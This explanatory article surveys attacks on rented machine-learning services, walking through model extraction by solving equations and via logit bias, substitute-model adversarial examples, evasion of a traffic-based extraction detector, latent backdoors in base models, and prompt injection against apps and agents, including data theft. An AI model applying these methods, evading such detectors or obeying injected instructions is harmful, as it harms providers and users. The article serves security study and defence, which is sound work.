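# Attacks on Cloud-Hosted Machine-Learning Services and the Risk of Shared Providers

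## What is a cloud-hosted model service, and who depends on whom?

A model service is a machine-learning model that a company runs on servers and lets other people use over the internet, usually for a charge per use. The customer's software sends an input, such as a photograph, a row of figures or a question in English, and gets back an output, such as a label, a score or a few paragraphs of text. The provider is the company that runs the model, whether or not it also made it. Researchers began to publish attacks on these services around 2016, and much of the early work aimed to copy or fool a single model. Ten years later, other companies' products depend on these services, and a break-in at one provider can expose the data of people who have never heard of that provider.

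Companies rented out machine-learning services before today's chatbots existed. In 2020, Qayyum, Ijaz and colleagues described in *Securing Machine Learning in the Cloud* how Google, Microsoft and Amazon let customers train and run models on hardware that small firms could not afford. They found 31 studies of attacks on such services or defences for them, including 19 that covered only attacks.

Customers reach a model through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, note that the interface usually lets customers only send inputs and receive outputs, without seeing the model's architecture or its parameters (the numbers it learned in training). Security researchers call this black-box access.

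### Why firms rent

A firm that rents a model doesn't have to buy the hardware or hire specialists to run it. In *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of owning the hardware instead. They considered open-weight models, whose makers publish the parameters (also called weights) so that anyone can run them. A model of about 30 billion parameters can run on a single $2,000 graphics card, while Kimi-K2, with a trillion parameters, needs sixteen data-centre processors, which cost about $240,000 in total. Leaving out staff costs, owning becomes cheaper than renting after H / (r − e) months, where H is the price of the hardware, r is the monthly price of renting a model to process the same amount of text, and e is the monthly electricity bill. At 2025 prices, this took 0.3 to 3 months for the small models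 and 8.7 to 69.3 months for Kimi-K2, depending on which commercial service was used for comparison.

It also assumes that the firm keeps its machine busy through every working day. The $2,000 card can process up to about 127 million tokens a month (a token is a word or part of a word, and providers bill by the token). A firm that needs only ten million would pay about $71 a month at the GPT-5 prices in the study, so the card would take more than two years to pay for itself. Pan and colleagues also give the figure of 0.3 to 3 months for firms of that size, but their own formula does not support it. Renting is often cheaper for light or irregular use, and it is the only choice for closed models, whose makers do not release the weights. A firm that wants to use an open-weight model without buying the hardware can rent access from an inference host, a provider that mainly runs models made by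 others.

### What black-box access hides

An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's answers. Zhao and colleagues consider this some protection against model extraction, the copying of a model by querying it.

The paying customer also cannot see which model file the provider loaded, whether the provider compressed the model to save money, or how many tokens the machine actually processed. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured six open-weight models at competing providers in three rounds and found that the same model could vary sharply in quality, speed and availability. One provider's copy was nearly normal on knowledge questions but "catastrophically degraded" on multi-step reasoning. A buyer who tried that copy on a few factual questions would probably have accepted it. Higher prices consistently bought speed but did not reliably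 predict quality.

### One request through a note-taking app

Notion, which makes a note-taking app, publishes a description of how its AI assistant works and a list of the suppliers that handle customers' data. Suppose an employee of one of its customers asks the assistant what the team decided about a delivery contract. The employee can log in to the app but has no API key for any model. For this service, the employer has a contract only with Notion, not with Notion's suppliers.

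Notion turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses it to search an index of the workspace's pages. Another company, Turbopuffer, supplies the database that holds the index. Notion then sends the question and the best-matching pages to a language model, so the text that leaves Notion includes passages the employee did not type and may not have read.

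To call an outside model, an app company needs an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer to the service. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, explain that such credentials tie a request to an account or project, which determines what the caller may do and how much it may use. Anyone with a copy of the key can therefore use the service at the account holder's expense. Companies often keep keys in environment variables, which are settings stored with a running program, so an intruder who can read those settings can read the keys.

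Some apps let users use their own key from an AI provider. Raycast, a productivity app, stores this key on the user's computer, and the contract remains between the user and the provider. But Raycast passes requests for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI through its own servers, so the text in them still reaches the app company.

Some companies insert a gateway at this point, a service that passes requests on to several providers. Typically the app company has a contract with the gateway and a key to it, and the gateway holds the keys to the providers. OpenRouter, one such gateway, does not store prompts (the texts that customers send) by default, but it makes exceptions for suspected child abuse material and for certain models that require retention to prevent misuse. It also scans requests in transit, sorts a small sample of prompts by category, and keeps metadata such as token counts for every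 request. The scanning and sorting require access to readable text. According to OpenRouter, each provider behind the gateway has its own policy on logging, retention and training, and outside tools such as search engines follow their own policies.

The request now reaches a company that runs a model. Notion has listed ten suppliers that host or serve models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, as well as Baseten, Modal and Fireworks AI, which supply computing infrastructure for serving models. Notion encrypts the text in transit, but in ordinary operation a host has to decrypt it before the model can process it, so the host can read the question, the pages and the answer. Notion has a written agreement with each supplier and by default forbids them to train on customers' data. Enterprise customers get zero data retention with most models, a contractual promise that the provider stores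 nothing after answering. On Notion's cheaper plans, the provider may keep the text for up to 30 days.

A host serves many customers, called tenants, on the same machines. The host may itself be a tenant of a cloud company. In early 2025, the *Subprocessors* page of Replicate, an inference host, listed Amazon Web Services, CoreWeave and Google Cloud as infrastructure suppliers. In July 2026, OpenAI listed six companies for cloud infrastructure: Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon Web Services and Cerebras. While the model processes text, that text is in the memory of the cloud company's machine, and whoever controls the machine could in principle read it unless the host uses processors that seal off their memory. The host has the contract and the credentials for the cloud account, and the employee has neither.

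The Association of Corporate Treasurers' *Nth-party service provider* entry quotes the Financial Stability Board, an international body, which defines a fourth party as a company that serves one's third-party supplier, and calls suppliers further out nth parties. The label depends on whose suppliers are being counted, so the inference host is a fourth party to the employer, and the host's cloud company is a fourth party to Notion. The glossary of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) defines a *key nth-party provider* as a company in a critical supplier's chain that is essential to the service. A cloud company can also offer a host's platform within its own service, as Microsoft does with Fireworks AI's platform in Foundry. Microsoft advises customers to check their settings because some of its AI suppliers are on by default. Notion's customers can sign up for notice of a new supplier,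 after which they have ten days to object.

Logs and analytics can also carry copies of a request to companies outside its direct path. Notion lists Splunk for security and application logs, and Confluent and StarTree for analytics on how people use its product. Depending on how the company has set it up, a log may hold a request's full text or only its time and size. The retention contract can also reduce the number of companies that have the text. OpenAI lists the data warehouse company Snowflake, along with Confluent, as handling API customers' data "except where Zero Data Retention (ZDR) is used".

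An analytics supplier may receive users' identities without seeing their prompts. OpenAI used Mixpanel to measure activity on its website for API customers. In November 2025, Mixpanel discovered that an intruder had exported a dataset containing names, email addresses, rough locations and account identifiers. OpenAI reported in *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) that no prompts or API keys were taken, but warned that criminals could use the stolen details to write convincing fake emails.

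### Five layers and five trust boundaries

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides a language-model service into five layers by function, regardless of which company performs each function.

| Layer | What happens there | Who usually runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model supply and customisation | Training the model and adapting it for customers | Provider, with outside data and software |
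| Inference runtime | Scheduling requests, processing several tenants' requests together, reusing earlier computation | Provider |
| Interface and metering | Checking keys, usage limits and content rules; billing | Provider |
| Context assembly | Joining the app's instructions, the user's question, retrieved pages and tool results into one prompt | App company |
| Output and downstream use | Showing the answer, carrying out actions | App company and its users |

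Notion's search for matching pages is part of context assembly. A model maker, an inference host and a cloud company can divide the provider's three layers among themselves, but the customer still sees one interface.

Zhou and colleagues also draw five trust boundaries, at the points where parties meet that have no reason to trust one another:

- Between the client and the interface. Everything that an outsider can learn or influence by sending queries crosses here.
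- Between tenants. One tenant's requests can change how quickly another gets an answer, which opens a side channel, a leak through timing, message size or some other by-product of the system's operation.
- Inside the prompt. The app company's instructions, the user's words and text from third parties ought to carry different authority, but the model receives them as one sequence of tokens, and no current model has a point at which it enforces the difference.
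- Between the customer and the provider, or any intermediary. The customer hands over data and gets back claims about which model ran and how many tokens it used.
- Between the provider and its upstream suppliers of training data, model files and software.

Several of these boundaries mattered little for an image classifier of 2016, which took a picture and returned a label. Zhou and colleagues see three differences between that generation and today's services. First, the interface is now ordinary language, so instructions and data arrive through the same channel. This makes prompt injection possible, in which somebody hides a command in a web page or document and the model follows it as if its user had given it. Second, the provider must still protect the model, but users can now also use the model against the provider, which promises that the model will refuse certain requests. Some users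 try to make it comply anyway. Third, tenants share a runtime, which processes their requests in common batches and stores the openings of prompts for reuse. The provider also charges by the token, which gives a dishonest provider a reason to miscount.

### Routes of attack and kinds of risk

An attacker can use the public interface, either with an ordinary account or by writing a document that an app will later fetch. This takes no break-in, since the service accepts the attacker's text as it would anyone's. An attacker may also break into the provider's own systems, using stolen staff credentials or a software flaw, to reach stored prompts, model files or customers' keys. A third route is through an intermediary or supplier, as in the Mixpanel intrusion. The same event can look different depending on which company's position is considered. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion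 customers’ chats* traces the November 2026 intrusion at Fireworks AI to Fireworks's cloud provider, while the intrusion reached Notion's customers through a supplier.

Academic research focuses heavily on attacks through the public interface. Of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues classified, 65 deal with an attacker who can only send queries, and five deal with one who works through the supply chain. They left out general cloud security, however, so their count does not show which route real attackers prefer.

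Organisations that depend on these services face three risks. Inherited weakness is the risk that a flaw in a rented model appears in the products built on it. A downstream company, one that builds on the model or resells access to it, cannot repair the model's weights because it doesn't have them, but it can add checks around the model or switch to another. Data exposure is the risk that text sent to a service leaks along the way, and it grows with every party that keeps a copy. Concentration risk arises when many organisations depend on the same few suppliers, so that one fault or break-in affects all of them.

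The best official figures on concentration come from British finance. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) survey, third parties supplied a third of all AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. The three most common suppliers in each category made up 73% of the cloud providers firms reported, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. These figures predate much of the present market. The Bank planned a new survey for 2026, and a public-private group it set up with the FCA is working on the concentration risk from outside model providers.

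Counting a firm's direct suppliers may also miss part of its dependence. Notion, OpenAI and Replicate all list Cloudflare, Amazon Web Services and Google as suppliers, so a firm that bought from all three services to spread its risk would still rely on the same suppliers for at least part of each service.

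## What can an attacker do through the public interface alone?

Researchers have shown that an attacker with an ordinary customer account can copy small models exactly and recover one layer of some large language models. The attacker can also train an imitation of a model and use it to test inputs meant to fool the original.

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives several reasons why someone might want to copy a model. At the time, BigML and Google let a model's owner charge other users for each prediction, so a customer who copied the model could stop paying. A spammer with a copy of a spam filter could test messages against it in private until one got through. A copy can also make it easier to reconstruct the training data.

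### Copying a simple model by solving equations

The simplest case is logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no questions. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of d input values, w is the list of d weights and b is the constant, or intercept. Rearranging the formula gives

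log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The attacker chose x, and the service returned p as its confidence in the answer, so only w and b are unknown. Each query gives one linear equation in these d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 queries are enough to find them as long as none of the equations follows from the others.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a lender's model scores applicants on income and debt, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker sends three queries:

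| Income, debt | Returned p | log(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.3775 | −0.5 | b = −0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 0.8176 | 1.5 | w₁ + b = 1.5 |
| 0, 1 | 0.1824 | −1.5 | w₂ + b = −1.5 |

The intercept is therefore −0.5, the weight on income is 2 and the weight on debt is −1. For an applicant with income 1 and debt 1, the sum is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which gives a probability of about 62%. The attacker can calculate this without querying the lender.

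The number of queries depends on how many inputs the model takes, not on the amount of training data. An attack on a model with ten inputs takes eleven queries. On the yes-or-no models that Tramèr and colleagues trained for their tests, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. It would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices.

This approach also works on models that choose among several classes, but their equations are not linear, so the attacker has to fit the unknowns numerically. A small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters was harder to copy. The copy agreed with the original on 98.68% of test inputs after 2,225 queries and on 99.96% after 11,125.

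Decision trees need a different method. A tree applies a series of tests to the input, such as whether a loan exceeds a certain sum, until it reaches an endpoint called a leaf. BigML returned a confidence score with each prediction, and these scores were precise enough to tell most leaves apart. An attacker could change one input value at a time and use jumps in the score to find the thresholds where the tree branched. BigML also accepted queries with some input values missing, which let the attacker map the tree from the top down.

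Tramèr and colleagues tried both methods on live services. On BigML, they copied a credit-scoring tree with 26 leaves in 1,150 queries and about ten and a half minutes, mostly spent waiting for answers. Amazon used logistic regression but first sorted numerical inputs into bins, so they had to find the edges of the bins before solving the equations. Their largest Amazon attack took 1,485 queries and two and a half minutes, and cost 15 cents. All the copies matched the originals on every input tested. The researchers had trained the target models themselves, in their own accounts, so the tests showed that the interfaces leaked enough information to copy a model, but not that anyone had copied a valuable commercial one.

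### What withholding confidences changed

If the service returns only the label, "approve" or "reject", and withholds the probability, the attacker can no longer set up the equations but can still search for the boundary between the two answers. The attacker takes one applicant whom the model approves and one whom it rejects, then repeatedly halves the gap between them to find where the answer changes. For the yes-or-no models, the attack took about 2,050 queries on average, some 50 times as many as when the service returned probabilities.

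An attacker who would accept a near-perfect copy could do better by training a model on the labels, querying the service on the cases where the copy was least certain, and training again. Tramèr and colleagues needed 827 queries on average to reach more than 99% agreement this way, and about 26,000 for models with several classes. For small neural networks, they used 108,200 queries per model and got 99.16% agreement on ordinary test inputs, but they doubted that copying would still be cheaper than paying for predictions as an ordinary customer.

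Rounding the probabilities helped less. Rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on the equation-solving attack, and even at two places the attack worked far better than one that used only labels. In the lender example, rounding to two places would give the attacker weights of 2.01 and −1.03 instead of 2 and −1. But some decision trees became much harder to copy at three or four places, because more of their leaves then shared a score.

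### Recovering one layer of a language model

Large language models have billions of parameters and take text as input, so nobody can write down equations for the parameters and solve them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) instead worked backward from the output, starting with the last layer.

To pick its next token, a language model first reduces the text so far to a list of h numbers, called the hidden vector. It then multiplies this vector by a matrix W to get a score, or logit, for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden vector. The open-weight LLaMA models, for example, have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and hidden vectors of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers. The length h, called the model's width, gives a rough idea of the model's total size, and companies often keep it secret.

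The attack works because so many scores come from so few numbers. Take an invented model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden vector of only two numbers. Three prompts might produce these scores:

- (1, 1, 3, 4)
- (2, 1, 5, 5)
- (1, 3, 5, 10)

The last list is five times the first minus twice the second. Every list the attacker gets from further prompts will also be a combination of the first two, because the model can vary only two numbers.

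The same argument works in general. Suppose the attacker stacks n lists of scores as the columns of a matrix Q. Then Q = W·H, where H holds the n hidden vectors, and the rank of Q (the largest number of columns of which none is a mixture of the others) cannot exceed h. Once the attacker has collected enough varied answers, the rank reaches h and stops growing. Rounding errors make this cutoff slightly inexact, so Carlini and colleagues looked for a sudden drop in the singular values of Q, which measure how much each independent direction contributes.

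On Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model, the count stopped at 2,048, the model's true width. The attack came within one of the published width for five of the six open models tested. The exception was GPT-2 Small, for which it returned 757, the number of its 768 dimensions that the model effectively uses.

Commercial services did not return the full list of scores. OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose, a setting known as logit bias. The researchers used this setting to bring an unlikely token into the top five, then read its probability and subtracted the boost. Repeating this across the vocabulary recovered the complete list for one prompt, and the attack needed thousands of such lists.

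With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tested five of its models:

| Model | Width found | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

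OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The researchers did not extract the layer from the models marked as estimates, in order to protect the weights.

The layer that Carlini and colleagues recovered from ada and babbage was nearly identical to the real one, except for an unknown change of coordinates. If a model's builders scrambled the hidden vector in some reversible way and unscrambled it inside W, every output would stay the same, so an attacker could not distinguish the two versions by querying the model. They also described a way to narrow this uncertainty using the model's final normalisation step, which puts all hidden vectors on a sphere. The scores therefore lie on a stretched sphere whose shape carries extra information. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) develops the mathematics of that refinement.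 It also shows that if a model passes its hidden vector through a narrower nonlinear stage, counting independent directions overstates how much the vector holds, but a different measure of dimension can reveal the bottleneck.

One layer is far from a working copy of a model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the layers beneath it and no immediate practical use for what they had taken. Their result matters mainly because it showed that a provider had exposed some of its model's exact parameters through two features that looked harmless.

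Google's PaLM-2 service was vulnerable too, and both companies changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. The paper sets out several possible fixes:

- A provider can remove logit bias and let customers only ban tokens, which stops the attack but takes a useful feature away.
- It can forbid the use of logit bias and probabilities in the same request. This makes the attack about ten times as expensive, but an attacker can still infer scores by adjusting the bias until the model's choice changes.
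- It can add noise to the scores, at some cost to honest users.
- It can pad the last layer with dummy dimensions. The researchers made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide in this way.

### Fooling a model through a substitute

A rough copy of a model can be enough to attack the original. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. To make one efficiently, an attacker wants the model's gradient, which shows for every pixel in an image whether making it lighter or darker would increase the model's error. Providers don't release gradients, so Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained a substitute model and used its gradient instead.

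The researchers began with a small set of images, asked the target service to label them and trained a substitute model on the labels. They then changed each image slightly in the direction that most affected the substitute's output, had the service label the new images, and trained the substitute again. The set doubled with each round, so 100 images became 6,400 after six rounds. Random images had not worked, probably because they looked nothing like the target's normal inputs.

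Once they had a substitute, they changed every pixel by a fixed amount, ε, in whichever direction increased the substitute's error:

altered image = original image + ε × sign(gradient)

Finally, Papernot and colleagues sent the altered images to the target. The attack transfers if an image made for the substitute also fools the target. They found that the gradients of the two models were correlated because both had learned similar boundaries between classes. Separately built models can make the same errors for the same reason.

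The researchers' main target was MetaMind, an online service that trained a digit-recognition model for them without revealing how. The model was 94.97% accurate. A substitute that started from 150 standard test images was only 81.20% accurate, yet MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the images made with it. When the substitute started from 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, MetaMind misclassified 78.72%. In a test on traffic signs, images made with the least accurate substitute fooled the target at least as often as those made with better ones. An attacker can therefore succeed with an inaccurate copy if it makes mistakes similar to the target's.

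The MetaMind figures depend on a fairly large change to the image. The size of the change, ε, was 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, though people could still read the digits. In a test against a model trained in the laboratory, images made with one substitute fooled the target about 22% of the time at ε = 0.25 and 85% at ε = 0.5, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the size of the change.

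Papernot and colleagues also attacked models hosted by Amazon and Google, which they had again trained in their own accounts. The Amazon model misclassified 96.19% of the altered inputs, and the Google model 88.94%. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports the same rates with only 800 queries to the victim. As *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out, the Google target was the Prediction API, which customers trained on their own data, rather than Cloud Vision, a ready-made image service that Google had trained on large amounts of its own data. The 2016 rates therefore don't show how well Cloud Vision would have resisted the attack.

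Some defences of the time tried to make adversarial examples harder to compute from the protected model. They did little to stop this attack, because the attacker computes the examples on a substitute model that has no such defence. An attacker can also estimate the target's gradient without a substitute, using the target's outputs for many slightly different inputs.

Image generators have since made substitutes easier to train. In *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures of each class the target could recognise, and trained a substitute on them before querying the target. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the substitute was 80.6% accurate before any queries and 87.86% accurate after 200,000, compared with about 93% for the target. Most of the substitute's accuracy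 came from the image generator, and a limit on queries would not have prevented that.

The queries still helped fool the target. With a budget of 150,000 queries, Shi and colleagues got the target to give a particular wrong answer for 70.72% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 29.76% for the best earlier method. Their targets were academic models, and a commercial service might have noticed or limited that many requests.

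### How well could researchers copy commercial services?

The answer depends on what counts as a good copy. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, from fidelity, the share on which the copy and the original agree. A faithful copy repeats the original's mistakes, but a copy that often disagrees with the original may still be accurate enough to be a strong rival product. Oliynyk and colleagues gathered 97 papers on copying the behaviour of models, 47 of them about image classifiers. They found that only a small fraction of the image attacks could be compared with one another, because the attackers' data, access and query budgets differed.

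In *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided part of this problem by running the same attacks on several live services. They sent face photographs and text to services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Face++, then trained copies on the emotions or sentiments the services returned. On one set of faces, the copy of Microsoft's service agreed with the original on 83.98% of images, while the copy of Amazon's agreed on only 63.53%. Part of the gap may be because Amazon's service sorted faces into eight emotions and the others used seven.

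These copies were much less exact than the perfect copies of 2016, but the copied services ran more complex models that the researchers had not trained themselves. Several techniques that had looked effective in the laboratory did little against live services. Choosing the most informative queries helped only slightly and sometimes made the copy worse. Giving the copy a more advanced architecture had a limited effect, while starting from a pretrained model mattered more. Coarser confidence scores weakened the attack but did not stop it.

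To see how the risk had changed over time, Liang and colleagues also compiled more than 1.7 million queries sent to commercial services from 2020 to 2022. They found that providers' model updates affected how well the attacks worked, and saw signs that providers had not invested much in protecting the models. The study is now mainly of historical interest because emotion and sentiment services return only a few scores, while the chat models that companies rent today return whole passages of text, which give an attacker far more to learn from when copying a model.

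### Distillation

Copying a language model usually means distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). Companies distill their own models to make smaller versions that are cheaper to run. A student that learns only from finished answers doesn't need access to the teacher's weights, so an outsider can also distill a model through its public interface. Zhao and colleagues cite research that used this general approach to reach performance similar to GPT-3.5's with few resources.

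Distillation doesn't recover the teacher's exact parameters, and the student may fail where the teacher succeeds. But an attacker who wants a useful product has little need for them. Carlini and colleagues left open whether recovering a layer poses any greater threat to a company than distillation does. The changes that OpenAI and Google made to their interfaces don't help against distillation, because a distiller can work from the text that every customer receives.

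Providers have reason to catch model theft early. Oliynyk and colleagues note that the law currently protects models as trade secrets, and argue that an owner has no legal means of protecting a model once it has leaked. A provider could limit how many requests each account can send, but an attacker can open more accounts, and the limit could also restrict honest customers who send many requests.

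### Looking for extraction in the traffic

A single request from someone copying a model can look entirely normal, such as a medical question or a passage from Wikipedia with a question attached. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) therefore tested whether a provider could detect copying by examining a large batch of requests, which they call a traffic window.

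Their detector turns each request into an embedding and compares a window of 1,500 requests with samples of earlier traffic that the provider believes to be honest. The comparison, called maximum mean discrepancy, uses three averages:

score = (similarity within the old traffic) + (similarity within the new window) − 2 × (similarity between the two)

If both batches contain the same mix of requests, a new request resembles the old ones about as much as they resemble each other, and the score is close to zero. For example, if all three averages are 0.6, the score is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.6 = 0. If the new requests resemble each other more (0.8) and resemble the old ones less (0.5), the score rises to 0.6 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.4. To set the alarm threshold, the detector scores many pairs of honest batches and uses the level that 95% of those scores fall below, so the provider needs no examples of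 attacks.

Liu and colleagues tested this detector on 14 combinations of honest and attacking requests, drawn from four published extraction methods. It raised a false alarm on only 0.3% of honest windows. It caught every window in which the attacker sent at least 25% of the requests, 93.7% of windows in which the attacker sent 10%, and 59.0% of those in which the attacker sent 5%, or 75 requests out of 1,500.

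A rival method, based on how far requests lie from the centre of normal traffic, caught 70.5% of the windows at 5% but raised false alarms on 14.2% of honest ones. A provider that checks 10,000 honest windows a day would get 1,420 false alarms instead of about 30. PRADA, an older detector designed for attacks on image models, did even worse when Liu and colleagues applied its original procedure to text. It flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, so its alarms were almost useless for telling the two groups apart.

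An attacker who knows about the detector can choose requests that look more like ordinary traffic. In a test with film reviews, this lowered detection at the 5% level from 84% to 70%, but it also lowered the copy's accuracy from 76.38% to 67.43%. Liu and colleagues tried only two such strategies on one task. An attacker who had a larger pool of questions, or who rewrote them in the style of real customers, might lose less accuracy.

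A patient attacker may be a more serious problem. If the attacker's requests are already in the supposedly honest sample, the detector learns to treat them as normal. With 1% contamination, detection at the 5% level fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. With 5% contamination, it fell to 0.3%, and the detector flagged 62.7% of honest windows because honest traffic no longer resembled the sample. A provider that discovers a copying operation only after several months may have trouble finding clean traffic from that period.

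Small windows rarely detect a diluted attack. In tests on five of the combinations, windows of 100 requests detected 1.2% of attacks at the 5% level, compared with 74.4% for windows of 1,500. A provider therefore has to pool requests, often from many customers, and an alarm on a pooled window doesn't identify the account responsible. To find that account, someone has to examine account details, payment records or timing, which the detector doesn't use.

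The legitimate traffic in these tests was also less varied than a real provider's. It came from collections such as film reviews, news articles and reading-comprehension questions, while a general chat service handles all of these at once, along with code, letters and homework. A new customer with an unusual but legitimate job could shift the mix of requests as much as an attacker does. Liu and colleagues ran their tests offline on stored requests, so nobody yet knows how often the detector would raise a false alarm on a large commercial service.

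## How do companies that build on a rented model inherit its weaknesses?

Most people meet a rented model inside another company's product, such as a contract-reading tool or a customer-service chat. The company's own code prepares the input, sends it to the model and handles the answer:

product(x) = g(S(f(x)))

Here x is whatever the user or an outside document supplies, f is the company's input handling, S is the rented model and g is the company's output handling. The input handling may add instructions, fetch documents or reject suspicious text. The output handling may filter the answer or decide whether to carry out an action the model proposes. The company controls f and g but not S. If some input makes S misbehave, the fault reaches users unless f blocks the input or g blocks the output.

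To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 50 products use the same model and an attacker finds an input that makes it misbehave. If 15 of the products block that input, the one discovery still exposes the other 35. The attacker may have to reword the input for some of them but doesn't have to find a new flaw for each. The same filters might block the next attack in all 50 products or in none.

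In practice, S also includes the software that serves the model and the platform that hosts it. A flaw in either can be worse for the downstream company, because an attacker who breaks into the server doesn't have to get past f or g.

### Flaws in a shared base model

Many companies start from a published model and train it further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning or transfer learning. *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) tested whether an attacker who has the published base model can fool the customised models that companies keep private.

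An image model works in layers, and each layer sees only what the previous one passes on. A company that wants to recognise 65 particular faces can copy every layer of a public face model except the last, freeze the copied layers and train a new last layer on its own photographs. The attacker downloads the same base model and alters a photograph of one person until the copied layers give nearly the same numbers as they do for somebody else:

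make D(T(x′), T(t)) as small as possible, while d(x′, x) < P

T gives the output of the last copied layer, x is the original photograph, x′ is the altered one, and t is a photograph of the person to impersonate. D measures the distance between the outputs for x′ and t, d measures the visible change from x to x′, and P is the limit on that change. If those outputs matched exactly, the private model would give x′ and t the same label, whatever the company had taught its last layer.

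Wang and colleagues tried this on four tasks, with 1,000 pairs of images for each:

| Task | Layers the company retrained | Model gave the attacker's chosen answer | Model gave any wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Last of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | Last of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | Last 6 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | All 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The limit on visible change differed between tasks, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but the attack clearly worked best where the company had copied the most. Retraining more layers isn't always possible. When the researchers cut the face data from 90 to 50 photographs per person, the model with one trainable layer still reached 97.69% accuracy, but a model with two more trainable layers reached only 19.1%. Companies with little data therefore have a good reason to retrain fewer layers, even though this makes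 their models more vulnerable.

Ordinary adversarial examples, made to fool the base model, fooled the customised models less than 0.3% of the time. The customised models had inherited how the base model represents images, but not its particular mistakes.

The attacker can do nearly all of this work offline. Microsoft's guidance for its security reviewers, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), points out that such an attack may leave no visible trail in the target's traffic. A detector that looks for unusual batches of queries would have almost nothing to examine.

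Wang and colleagues also built models by following tutorials for three popular tools. The attack succeeded 96.5% of the time on the model from Google's tutorial, 99.4% on Microsoft's and 88.0% on PyTorch's. Microsoft's tutorial retrained every layer by default, but the researchers had switched to the last-layer method. Even after they retrained every layer of the PyTorch model, the attack succeeded 87.4% of the time, probably because the short training run had barely changed the weights.

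The best defence tested was to retrain the customised model so that its internal numbers moved away from the base model's. In face recognition, this cut the attack's success rate at producing a chosen wrong answer from 92.6% to 30.87%, while the model's accuracy fell from 98.55% to 95.69%. The attack could still cause a wrong answer of some kind 91.45% of the time. Training took about two hours instead of several minutes, and each company would have to retrain its own customised model.

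An attacker can also plant a flaw in the base model. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) describes latent backdoors, which are hidden behaviours in a base model that take effect in models customised from it. It reports successful attacks on the recognition of traffic signs, irises and politicians' faces. Only one of four defences disrupted the attacks, and it could reduce accuracy.

A company might want to know whether a model it has bought descends from a base model with a known backdoor. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2021) describes a test for this. The test correctly identified the base for 19 of 27 models with a backdoored base and 15 of 27 with a clean one. The two kinds of base were hard to tell apart because the backdoored ones were fine-tuned from the clean ones. The test made too many errors to clear a model for use, but it could give a buyer a reason to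 investigate.

Language models show a similar pattern. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that models fine-tuned from a published model were significantly more vulnerable to inputs designed to get past that model's safeguards than to inputs designed against unrelated models.

### Prompt injection in finished products

A company that rents a language model without changing it also inherits the model's inability to keep instructions apart from data. This weakness makes prompt injection possible. Researchers have tested how often finished products block such attacks.

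*Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (2023) reports that 31 of 36 real applications (86%) were vulnerable to a prompt injection attack. The researchers had no access to the applications' code. In some cases they could use the application's model for their own purposes, and in others they could read the hidden instructions that the company had written for it. The applications and the models beneath them have changed since 2023, so the figure doesn't show how many products are vulnerable today, but the underlying weakness remains.

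Zhou and colleagues collected results for products that do more than answer questions:

- In InjecAgent, a test of models that use tools, hidden instructions succeeded in 24% of attempts against an agent built on GPT-4. Some of these attacks sent private data to an outsider.
- In PoisonedRAG, researchers added five malicious texts for each question they wanted to corrupt to a collection of millions of documents. The application gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time.
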